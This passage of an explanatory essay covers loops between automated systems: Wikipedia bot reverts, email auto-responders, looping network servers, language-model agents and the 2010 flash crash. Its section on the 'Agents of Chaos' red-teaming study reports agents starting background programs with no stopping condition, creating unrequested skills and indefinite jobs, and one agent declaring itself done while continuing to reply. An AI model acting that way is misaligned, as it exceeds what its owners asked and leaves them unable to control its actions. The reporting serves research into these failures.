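The same reasoning applies to the language links. When someone renamed an article and someone else later restored its old name, bots updated the links in every other edition and then changed them all back. For an article in 50 languages, one such reversal could produce up to 49 reverts between bots. Subjects with articles in nearly every language would accumulate the most reverts, which could explain why the same articles recur across editions just as well as conflicting naming rules could.

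### The recount

Halfaker had made this argument a few months earlier in *Wikipedia bots fight* (Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer, 2017), a research roundup in the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. He wrote that the original researchers had assumed a revert between bots meant the same as a revert between people and had not checked what the edits contained. He also objected to Yasseri's comment to a news agency that the bots lacked central supervision, pointing out that English Wikipedia and many other editions have groups that must approve bots.

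Geiger and Halfaker collected every revert of one bot by another on seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945, of which 561,936 were to articles. Most of the rest were on discussion pages and in administrators' work queues. One page, where people and bots report suspected vandals, had 54,946 because some bots file reports and others remove them after an administrator has dealt with them.

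In articles, 528,104 of the reverts, or 93.9%, drew no response from the reverted bot on the same page. Another 4.5% were in exchanges where the reverted bot responded once, and 1.5% were in longer exchanges. This seems to contradict Tsvetkova and colleagues, who found that bots were more likely than people to return a revert, but the two groups counted differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, so if Xqbot reverted DarknessBot on one page and DarknessBot reverted Xqbot on another, they recorded a revert in each direction. Geiger and Halfaker counted the exchanges on each page separately. Geiger and Halfaker's method is better for finding loops, because a bot that undoes an edit on one page does not provoke a response on a different page.

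The median time between a bot's edit and another bot's revert of it was 62 days, and on English Wikipedia it rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. A long delay makes it more likely that something changed in the meantime, such as an article's title or a Wikipedia policy, but it doesn't rule out a loop, because a slow bot can still be stuck in one.

The researchers worked out what the bots had been doing from the short comment that a bot leaves with each edit. They wrote more than 60 search patterns, one for each type of comment, and checked random samples of the matching edits by hand. Fixing double redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

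The largest burst of apparent conflict turned out to be a planned operation. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. Its operator was Adam Shoreland, an employee of the German Wikimedia association, who had proposed the work in February, obtained approval within two days, and kept a public page tracking it. The language links had moved to Wikidata, so the copies in each article were redundant, and Addbot removed them. Nobody raised a major objection. (The figure must include edits that the main count leaves out, since Geiger and Halfaker found only 99,694 reverts between bots in English articles in all of 2013.)

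The table shows how many of the 561,936 reverts in articles still count as real conflict as the definition becomes stricter. The second and third rows combine figures that Geiger and Halfaker reported separately.

| Definition of conflict | Reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One bot undid another bot's edit | 561,936 | 100% |
| The same two bots did so more than once on the same article | 33,832 | 6.0% |
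| As above, and within 180 days of the reverted edit | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| Known bot fights, reverts whose comments included the word "revert", and reverts of unknown type | about 19,700 | 3.5% |
| Reverts that meet both of the last two definitions | 3,007 | 0.5% |

Geiger and Halfaker gave 0.5% as their best estimate and 4% as the upper limit. Their classification deserves some doubt, because a bot's comment is text that its owner wrote in advance. One bot that was deleting references, for example, kept reporting that it had rescued them. Two bots that matched a page to different foreign articles would both have described their edits as ordinary link maintenance, and the search patterns would have classified those edits as harmless. The sample checks reduce that risk, but the researchers admitted they could not examine cases outside English as closely. Of the 1,732 reverts from known fights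 that met the last definition, 1,722 were on English Wikipedia. They identified no fights in the Japanese, Portuguese and French editions, which may partly reflect where they knew how to look.

Even so, the classification has a limited effect on the estimate. In 16,499 cases, bots maintaining language links reverted each other more than once on the same article within 180 days. If all of these were real conflicts, the total would be about 3.5% of reverts, still below the upper limit. Without the classification, the estimate would be 6%, the share of reverts in which the same two bots met more than once. The main conclusion, that the great majority of these reverts were not fights, therefore relies mostly on counting and only partly on judgement. Reverts of other bots were also a small part of what bots do, making up between 0.5% and 1% of their edits to articles in every edition studied.

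Both researchers had volunteered on Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and Halfaker still worked there. Their background helped them interpret the records, but it also gave them an interest in showing that Wikipedia managed its bots well. They published their code, data and samples for others to check.

Their yearly figures support Tsvetkova and colleagues on one point. After the move to Wikidata, reverts between bots on Chinese Wikipedia fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016. On English Wikipedia they fell from 99,694 to 13,245, about the same as in 2010. Much of the difference probably comes from reverts involving double redirects, which people were still creating by renaming articles. These made up 45% of the English total and 9% of the Chinese total.

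### Loops that did happen

In some of the remaining cases, two bots did get stuck undoing each other's work. A person had to notice each of these conflicts, and that took from days to years.

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and updated them every day. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's title twice, once as the address and once as the text to display. FrescoBot, which tidied link syntax, shortened any link where the two were identical. It did this every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The cycle produced 41 reverts from April 2010 to October 2012, or about one every three weeks.

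The loop probably lasted so long because the owners did not disagree about what the pages should contain and both forms of the link look the same to a reader. It ended after someone raised it on a discussion page and Mathbot's owner changed the program. By then the bots had made a few dozen pointless edits.

At the same time, Mathbot was in a second loop with several other bots, which were correcting its links for a different reason. It linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages (lists of articles that share a name), and Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links. The other bots replaced them with direct links, and Mathbot restored the originals. This time the owners disagreed. When a member of the group behind the correcting bots noticed the loop, Mathbot's owner argued that the index was useful as it stood and that the other bots should make an exception for it. The debate lasted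 two months, ran to 17,500 words and involved dozens of people. In the end Mathbot followed the guidelines in the public lists, and the mathematicians kept a separate list for internal use.

In July 2016 a much faster loop formed between AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II. Cyberbot II was supposed to add links to archived copies when the web links in references had died, but a bug sometimes made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing text, including the dead link, so Cyberbot II processed the reference again. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 across 15 articles.

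Cyberbot II had a bug that its owner could have found by testing the bot alone on a dead link. Running alone, it would have damaged each reference only once. But AnomieBOT, which was working as designed, repaired the references, and Cyberbot II then broke them again. Several Wikipedians contacted Cyberbot II's owner, who quickly switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted the bot and posted an explanation.

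RussBot and Cydebot both moved articles between categories, the labels that group articles by subject. In August 2009 Wikipedians decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove a note on the new category's page that redirected to the old name. RussBot followed such notes, so it moved the articles back to the old category. Cydebot then moved them to the new one again, creating a loop.

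RussBot's owner was monitoring the bot closely and soon saw what was happening. The owner removed the outdated note and suggested that Cydebot's owner add a safeguard against the same mistake.

In this last case, both programs were correct, and so was their division of labour. They failed because they read their instructions from different places. Testing the bots together would have caught this loop only if someone had thought to test what happens when an administrator forgets to update one of the instructions.

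Whether editors noticed a loop seems to have depended mostly on its speed and visible damage. Cyberbot II was removing sources from articles, and several editors complained. Mathbot and FrescoBot made changes that readers couldn't see, at a pace that hardly stood out in a page's history. The loops that last longest on Wikipedia may well be the least harmful, although this would not hold where a slow change has effects that nobody checks.

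Geiger and Halfaker found no genuine conflict between bots that Wikipedians had not already noticed and resolved. That is encouraging, but their evidence favours resolved cases, because an unnoticed conflict leaves no discussion to explain the edits. Any unnoticed conflicts would probably be among the 962 quickly reverted edits that they could not classify.

### Later work

The first group's closest thing to a reply came seven years later in *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines. In it, two of the original researchers cited Geiger and Halfaker's study and accepted its main point, writing that reverts between bots rarely indicate a direct conflict of opinion and are mostly routine maintenance, or else reflect conflicts between the bots' owners. They now described the variety of Wikipedia's bots as a source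 of resilience.

Some later work still repeats the original interpretation. Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions, and describes pairs that reverted each other for years before anyone noticed. The chapter does not cite Geiger and Halfaker. It also gives Portuguese Wikipedia a revert ratio seven times that of German Wikipedia, but omits the earlier caveat that the difference disappears after adjusting for how much the bots edit. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still give Wikipedia's bots as an example of software agents that can develop persistent conflicts. Mathbot and FrescoBot show that this can happen, but the 2017 totals are poor evidence that it happens often.

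Newcomb and Mangane's *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, an undergraduate study from the University of Minnesota's 2021 summer research programme, examined more recent edits, made by four of English Wikipedia's most active bots in the first three weeks of January 2019. It found no conflict between bots. Nearly all reverts of AvicBot's and Cyberbot I's edits were self-reverts, made as each bot deleted and rewrote its own lists and tables. When people reverted AnomieBOT's edits to articles, 93% of the time they were also removing another person's edit that the bot had tidied up.

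The students did find malfunctions. On 7 January a bot called RonBot put many football players into a category for players with no declared position, although most of their articles already listed one. Other editors reported the error, and it took two or three days before the owner appeared to be working on a repair. The students also found a small loop between a bot and people. Several users tried to change a page that tallied votes, and Cyberbot I reversed their changes each time, until one of them moved the page to where the bot would not find it.

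Their study is weaker evidence against slow loops. They counted only reverts made within 24 hours, which would usually exclude those of a bot like FrescoBot that returns every month or two. They also started with random samples of ten edits per bot and took further samples where something looked interesting, so they could easily have missed a rare event.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns Wikidata. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested investigating whether the link bots had carried their conflicts there. According to *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023), about 100 bots are active on the site each month, and bots make 52% of all edits. *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks* (2022) comes closest to a measurement. It counts an edit war when someone adds a value, someone removes or replaces it, and the original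 value later returns. The property with the most edit wars was "sex or gender", followed by "instance of", which records what kind of thing an entry describes. But the count does not separate bots from people, and it includes vandalism that others have cleaned up.

Wikidata probably has fewer link conflicts than Wikipedia had, because an article in 50 languages now needs one shared list of 50 titles instead of 2,450 separate links, and a rename means correcting one entry. Two bots could still change the same entry back and forth if their rules select different articles for it, and every edition that draws its links from Wikidata would show the changes.

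## Programs that keep answering each other

Two Wikipedia bots undo each other's work only if their rules require different versions of a page. Programs that answer messages can get stuck in a loop even when their rules don't conflict. Each replies to every message it receives and cannot recognise when a message comes from another program. This usually causes no trouble because the other party is a person, who eventually stops writing. When the other party is also a program, neither program's rules end the exchange.

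### Out-of-office replies

Suppose Ana and Ben both turn on automatic replies before a holiday, and Ana's last email arrives after Ben has left. Ben's program replies that he is away, Ana's program replies that she is away, and Ben's program replies to that message too. If each reply takes five seconds, the two mailboxes receive a total of 17,280 messages a day until Ana or Ben returns or a mailbox fills up.

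*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out rules to prevent automatic email responders from continually answering each other. The document, also known as RFC 3834, belongs to the series in which internet engineers publish their standards. It starts from the principle that an automatic responder must not blindly answer every message it receives.

Under these rules, every automatic reply should carry the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, the part of an email that mail software reads and people rarely see. Messages that a program sends on a schedule should have the value "auto-generated" instead. A responder should not answer any message with this line unless the value is "no", which means a person wrote it. Moore also suggested starting the subject with "Auto:" for human readers only, and advised against writing software that relies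 on it.

The mark works only if one program adds it and the other checks for it. If Ben's program does neither, it will answer Ana's marked notice with an unmarked one, which looks to Ana's program like ordinary mail. Another of Moore's rules works without Ben's cooperation. A responder should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days, and Moore recommended seven days as the default. Ana's program keeps a list of addresses and dates, so it can reply to Ben once and then send him nothing more for the rest of that period.

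Moore also allowed a responder to leave the return address of its notices empty, so the other program has nowhere to reply. This is less reliable because some mail systems sent automatic replies to the visible sender's address instead.

### Constant and multiplying loops

Ana's and Ben's programs form a constant loop, with a gain of 1. A mailing list can raise the gain, because it delivers each message to every subscriber. If *k* subscribers have automatic responders that reply to the whole list, each automatic message draws a reply from each of the other *k* − 1 responders. The table shows how many new messages appear in each round after one responder posts a notice.

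| Round | 2 responders | 3 responders | 5 responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Subscribers without a responder don't add to the growth, but they still receive every message. On a list with 500 subscribers and three responders, the 32 messages in the fifth round result in about 16,000 deliveries.

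Even a constant loop can build up, because each new message that sets it off adds another chain of replies alongside the old ones.

Moore used an old programmers' term, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", for loops in which one message causes several others and each of those does the same. Two of the rules apply directly to such loops: an automatic reply should normally go to only one recipient, and an absence notice should go out only if the absent person's own address is among the addressees. The second rule prevents absence notices in reply to most list mail, which is addressed to the list instead. In *RFC3834*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, Stuart (2004) welcomed Moore's document as something to cite when reminding subscribers whose responders answered list mail.

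The seven-day limit helps here too. If five responders each answer each of the other four at most once a week, they send no more than 20 messages in that week. Without the limit, they would send more than a million in the tenth round alone.

### Error messages that draw error messages

Network services can get into the same kind of loop far faster than email. The CERT Coordination Center's *UDP Port Denial-of-Service Attack* (1996) warned about two simple test services that ran on many machines. One sends back whatever it receives, and the other sends a string of characters in response to anything. An attacker could make the two answer each other by forging the sender's address on a message, creating enough traffic to cripple both machines and congest the network between them. The attacker didn't need an account on either machine. The center recommended switching both services off, since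 as far as it knew hardly anyone needed them.

That remedy does not work for services people depend on. *Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024) reports loops among servers for three widely used protocols: DNS, which looks up the network addresses of websites; NTP, which sets computers' clocks; and TFTP, which transfers files. Many of these loops occur because a faulty server responds to an error message with an error message of its own. If its partner has a similar fault, the two continue indefinitely.

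The internet has a defence against circling traffic that works on individual packets. Each packet carries a counter that every router on its path reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. This stops a packet that misconfigured routers keep passing around, but it doesn't stop two servers from answering each other, because every reply is a new packet with a new counter.

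Pan and colleagues identified about 296,000 vulnerable servers. About 249,000 of them ran one of the three popular protocols. Of the 31 billion possible pairs of these servers, 5.3 billion, or roughly one in six, could loop. Tests on a random sample, through a relay that limited the traffic, suggested that about 88% of those 5.3 billion pairs actually would.

Testing billions of pairs directly was impossible, so the researchers studied the servers one at a time. They sent each server a few messages that should draw no answer, such as error messages, and recorded the replies. They then grouped similar replies and sent examples from each group to all the servers. This showed, for instance, that server A answers message *x* with message *y*, and that server B answers *y* with *x*. Each reply is harmless alone, but together they make an endless loop. Some loops cycle through four different messages.

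The method can predict how two servers will interact without connecting them because a server usually gives the same kind of reply to the same kind of message. The method also depends on testing servers with the messages that other faulty servers produce. A developer who tested a server only with well-formed requests would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Better standards would help, because few of those that Pan and colleagues examined explicitly rule out such loops. Some include advice against answering an error with another error, which some developers ignored. Others do not specify what a server should do with meaningless data. The researchers also found loops between servers running different protocols, so fixing one protocol at a time would leave some loops in place.

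These loops are partly attacks, because someone has to start them, usually with a forged message. But the attacker controls neither server and exploits a reaction that neither owner intended. In *Loop DoS*, a 2024 announcement from CISPA, the German research centre where the three worked, Rossow said that as far as the team knew, nobody had used this kind of attack in practice. It would be easy to exploit, however, and once it started, even the attackers would be unable to stop it. Google had already had a related problem. *Preventing Cross-Service UDP Loops in QUIC* (2024), an entry in the link log inks, quotes a Google post about looping that had affected its version of QUIC, a protocol for web traffic, more than once.

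### Two agents told to relay messages

Unlike mail responders, agents that run on language models can read the conversation, so in principle they can notice that it is going nowhere. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few attempts to test this with agents that had real tools. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, stored memory and scheduled jobs, and they talked to people and to each other mainly on the chat service Discord.

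The looping experiments began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Without that user, the exchange might have ended by itself.

The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose, using two agents called Ash and Flux. Both belonged to the same owner and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The attempts escalated in four steps:

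| What a researcher asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ash should check for recently changed files until nothing had changed | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Ash should write the time of its last check into a file and watch that file | Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete |
| Ash should compare notes with Flux | The agents talked for about six minutes, until Flux ended the conversation |
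| Each agent should answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question | The agents talked for about an hour, then ended their scheduled relay jobs |

In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash correctly explained the confusion but did nothing about it.

The fourth attempt is the one people describe as an endless loop. Shapira and colleagues first reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Their later web version says it lasted about one hour on 8 February and gives no token count. The shorter figure is more credible because the team later checked the paper against the agents' logs. Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* collects the corrections from this check. Even the original figures would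 mean modest use, at under 300 tokens an hour.

The researchers had told both agents to keep the exchange going, and a rule that every reply must end in a question makes it hard for a conversation to end naturally. Ash and Flux were also not independently designed. The experiment therefore shows that agents will follow an instruction that has no stopping point, at least for a while, but not how often unrelated agents would start such an exchange by themselves. In both conversations the agents eventually stopped without help, which a simple mail responder could not have done. But scheduled jobs often failed to run before a software upgrade on 10 February, which may have made long exchanges harder to sustain.

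During their hour of conversation, the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a new skill, and Flux set up a job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely. None of this was part of the original request.

A less dramatic episode in the same study may be more relevant to everyday use. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to messages it had already answered, because the instruction contained no rule for when a conversation was over. The researchers asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages. Mail programmers had dealt with much the same problem decades earlier by making automatic responders record whom they had answered.

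An agent that decides to stop replying can still continue if the software around it prompts it to answer every message. Under pressure from a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to mute a channel, and each incoming message started another round of processing.

Moore's rules do not directly help with agents on Discord, because Moore wrote them for email and had not considered instant messaging. Agents with different owners increasingly share channels. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a discussion site restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

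### Two models with nothing to do

An endless exchange between language models might be easy to spot if the models ended up repeating themselves. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two models write to each other without a task or instructions. They used Mistral Nemo Base (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion), which different companies had trained on different data.

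The researchers started 50 conversations, each from one sentence. They took ten sentences each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and the output of another language model. Mistral's model continued the sentence, Llama continued Mistral's text, and they alternated for 25 turns, each writing once per turn. Each contribution could be at most 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, so a conversation contained no more than 2,500 tokens.

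In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models began repeating themselves before the end. One conversation began with the atmosphere of train stations, moved on to coffee shops, and eventually became a list of local places the writer liked to go, including the grocery store, pharmacy, post office and library. Once one model produced a pattern like this, the other tended to copy it. The other 15 conversations did not become repetitive, though some wandered far from their subject or suddenly turned into computer code or lists of numbers.

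The design made repetition more likely. Both models were base models, which continue a text and aren't trained to answer a person. Each saw only the other's latest contribution, which the token limit often cut off mid-sentence. If that contribution was a list of similar sentences, the obvious continuation was another similar sentence, and the model had no earlier conversation to return to. Language models can also get stuck repeating themselves when they write alone, so the repetition may not have required a second model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and modern agents with long memories and instructions may behave differently.

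The study is useful mainly as a test of whether repetition can serve as a warning sign. Maiti and colleagues built a simple detector that compares each contribution with the previous one and raises an alarm if three comparisons in a row show very little difference. Comparing meaning, using numerical representations of the texts, gave the clearest signal because it also catches reworded repetition. The experimenters fixed the number of turns in advance, so the study cannot show whether the models would have stopped on their own.

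Such a detector would flag a pair of models repeating a list of shops. It would probably have missed Ash and Flux, which spent their hour together designing a new protocol. A conversation can keep producing new text without serving any purpose that either owner would recognise.

### Loops inside one agent program

Many reports of agents that don't stop concern a single program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies *infinite agentic loops*, in which an agent program keeps calling a model, a tool or another agent without an effective limit. The sub-agents in such a program may exchange messages, but one team has usually written the whole program.

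One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code sends a conversation to a model, and if the output contains a request for a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the output contains no such request. The loop usually ends, but the code sets no maximum number of rounds and no time limit, so only the model's output can end it.

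Token use in such a loop grows faster than the number of rounds, because the model processes the whole conversation each time. If every round adds 500 tokens, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens in total over 100 rounds and about 250 million over 1,000. The same applies to two agents that exchange messages at a constant rate, if each rereads the full conversation before replying. Some agent software, including OpenClaw, compresses old text, which slows the growth.

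Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches source code for such paths and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It flagged 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of those scanned. That share could understate the problem, because the tool may have missed some loops and the review covered only those it flagged. The researchers also excluded cases where an agent's lack of progress can be detected only from the meaning of its messages. However, the confirmed failures are paths that could repeat without limit, and they may not have done so in actual use.

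Popular agent frameworks let developers cap the number of rounds, but developers sometimes omit the cap, set it ineffectively, or attach it to the wrong part of the program. In Bisheng's code, for example, one exit ends an inner loop but not the outer loop that keeps calling the model.

A tool like this can find the problem because the whole loop is in code it can read. Ana's out-of-office program would pass the scan, since it sends one reply to each message and then finishes. Its loop depends on Ben's program, which the tool can't read because it belongs to someone else.

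## The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and no news explained the fall or the recovery. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped almost 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, as MarketWatch reported in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The usual explanation is a feedback loop through trading volume. A fund's program sold in proportion to how much everyone else was trading, and its sales led high-frequency traders' programs to trade more, which made the fund's program sell more. As with two automatic mail responders, each program's owner controlled only part of the loop.

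This explanation comes from the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes their joint findings, released on 30 September 2010. The exchange at the centre of the explanation objected to it the next day, and economists have since questioned parts of it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash.

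### Futures contracts, order books and liquidity

A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini S&P 500, the contract in this case, tracks an index of 500 large US companies. The two sides settle in cash, at $50 for each point the index has moved. In May 2010 one contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares, and its price moved in steps of a quarter of a point. An investor who owns shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-minis, because a gain on the futures would offset the loss on the shares.

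All E-mini trading took place on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago. A trader there can add an offer to the order book and wait, or accept the best offer already waiting. Liquidity is how easily someone can trade a large amount without moving the price much, and it depends on how many offers are waiting near the current price.

Suppose 500 buy offers are waiting at each price step. Someone who sells 1,500 contracts at once uses up three steps, and the price falls by 0.75 points, or less than 0.1%. If only 50 offers are waiting at each step, the same sale uses up 30 steps and the price falls by about 0.7%. A program that reacts to price changes would then be reacting to a drop ten times as large.

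Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so the market relies on intermediaries who buy, hold for a short time and sell again. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010 and the accounts on both sides of each trade. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, about 15 of these accounts were active each day, and they did 34% of all trading.

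### From 2:32 to 3:08 pm

Investors were already nervous that day because of bad economic and political news from Europe. At 2:32 pm New York time, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge part of its share portfolio. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but the economist Eric Aldrich and two colleagues later identified it as Waddell & Reed.

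The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. The rule uses volume as a measure of how much the market can absorb, and a seller who never accounts for more than a small share of trading seems unlikely to overwhelm the market.

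| Time (pm) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs buy most of what sellers offer |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before, while the price falls another 1.7% |
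| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 buy offers remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to its level before the drop |

The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and at once sold equivalent shares elsewhere to profit from small price differences. Like the long-term buyers, they took contracts out of circulation. High-frequency traders did not, because they try to hold very little. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they started selling too, in competition with the fund.

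In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders mostly bought from and sold to one another, which the staff called "hot-potato" trading. This trading came to about 1,900 contracts a second, while the entire E-mini market had averaged 99 a second over the previous three days. The fund's program counted every trade as volume, whether a contract was sold to a pension fund or passed through several trading firms in a second.

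The pause was an existing safeguard called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the next stop order's level and trigger another sale, so these simple instructions alone can create a growth loop. Stop Logic prevents the exchange from carrying out a chain of stop orders that would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, about 0.6% at the time.

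During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but it was long enough for programs to fill the order book with new buy orders.

### The fall in individual shares

The arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market. Someone who buys an E-mini contract because it looks cheap can sell SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, or shares in the companies in that index. That protects the arbitrageur but moves the selling into the share market. SPY also fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:45.

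The most extreme prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms had set their programs to pause after unusually large price movements so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. That was sensible for each firm, but many programs paused or reduced their offers within the same few minutes. This simultaneous withdrawal was a kind of crowding, and it left some sell orders with hardly any buyers.

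Sell orders from ordinary investors, including many stop orders that the falling prices had triggered, then arrived in these nearly empty markets. Some trades went through at stub quotes, such as bids of a cent or offers of $100,000. Market makers had posted these quotes only because the rules required them to quote some price at all times, and they never expected anyone to trade at those prices.

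Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. In a 2012 study published by the CFA Institute, Ananth Madhavan found that the extreme movements were related to fragmentation, the spread of trading in one security over many exchanges. A sell order can use up the buy orders on one exchange while buyers wait on another.

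### A sketch of the volume loop

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how the 9% rule could have fed on itself. Suppose the fund's program sells *S* contracts in a minute, and each contract sold sets off *m* further trades as intermediaries pass it around. The program has then caused a volume of *S* × (1 + *m*), and in the next minute it sells 9% of that. It also sells 9% of whatever trading would have happened anyway. The loop gain is therefore

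*g* = 0.09 × (1 + *m*),

which is greater than 1 if *m* is more than about 10.

The table assumes that other trading continues at the average for the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts a minute.

| Further trades per contract sold (*m*) | Loop gain | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 533 | 585 | 129 minutes |
| 5 | 0.54 | 533 | 1,105 | 66 minutes |
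| 10 | 0.99 | 533 | 2,611 | 17 minutes |
| 15 | 1.44 | 533 | 6,287 | 9 minutes |

With a gain of 0.99, selling would eventually level off at about 53,000 contracts a minute. The program runs out of contracts long before selling reaches that rate, so the sale can become very rapid even if the gain does not exceed 1.

The real sale took about 20 minutes, which corresponds to an *m* between 9 and 10 in the model. If other trading was twice as busy as normal, which is plausible on such a nervous day, an *m* of about 7.5 gives the same duration. The gain is below 1 in both cases. These values are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that the fund's sales caused all the additional trading, when frightened investors and other programs also had their own reasons to trade.

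The model does not include prices. Passing a contract back and forth adds to the volume without necessarily pushing the price down, since every trade has a buyer. The price fell because the program kept selling faster while fewer and fewer people were willing to hold what it sold. The staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially in volatile markets, but the 9% rule relied on volume as such a sign.

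The model also leaves out other sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of these. The value of *m* surely changed too. A contract may reach a long-term buyer after a single trade when there are plenty of them, but it can pass between intermediaries many times when those buyers disappear, so the gain would have risen just as the market weakened.

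### The exchange's objections

CME Group (2010) replied on 1 October that the fund's orders were too small to have caused the crash. It reported that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million contracts, and less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed. They made up less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the pause, when the market fell fastest. CME added that the orders were legitimate and that more than half of the contracts were sold as the market rose.

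The program's share of the day's volume means little, because the sale lasted only 20 minutes. Its share of volume during the sale is not evidence against a feedback loop either. The program aimed for 9% of volume, so its share would have stayed near 9% whether it was selling 500 contracts a minute or 5,000.

The 5% figure is more informative. A program that sets its pace by the previous minute's volume falls behind when volume surges. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the first minute's trading is only 4.5% of the second's, so the rule would produce a share under 5% if volume nearly doubled every minute. But a share that small also means that other people and programs made more than 95% of the sales in those minutes. The fund's program could have driven the fall only if it triggered many of those other sales, and CME's figures don't show whether it did.

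CME's last point is the strongest argument against blaming the fund's selling alone. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, roughly 2,600 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than 6,000 a minute. It was still following the high trading volume, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, yet the price rose because there were more buyers. This suggests that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return, even though it did not stop the fund's program. CME credited the pause with setting off the rally, but a single event cannot rule out that buyers were about to return anyway.

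CME was defending its own market, and in the same statement it urged regulators to impose stricter rules on share exchanges, including pauses like its own. But its figures are consistent with the staff's.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Some people suspected that high-frequency traders' programs had caused the crash by trading erratically or switching strategy. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by comparing trading during the crash with trading on the three ordinary days before it.

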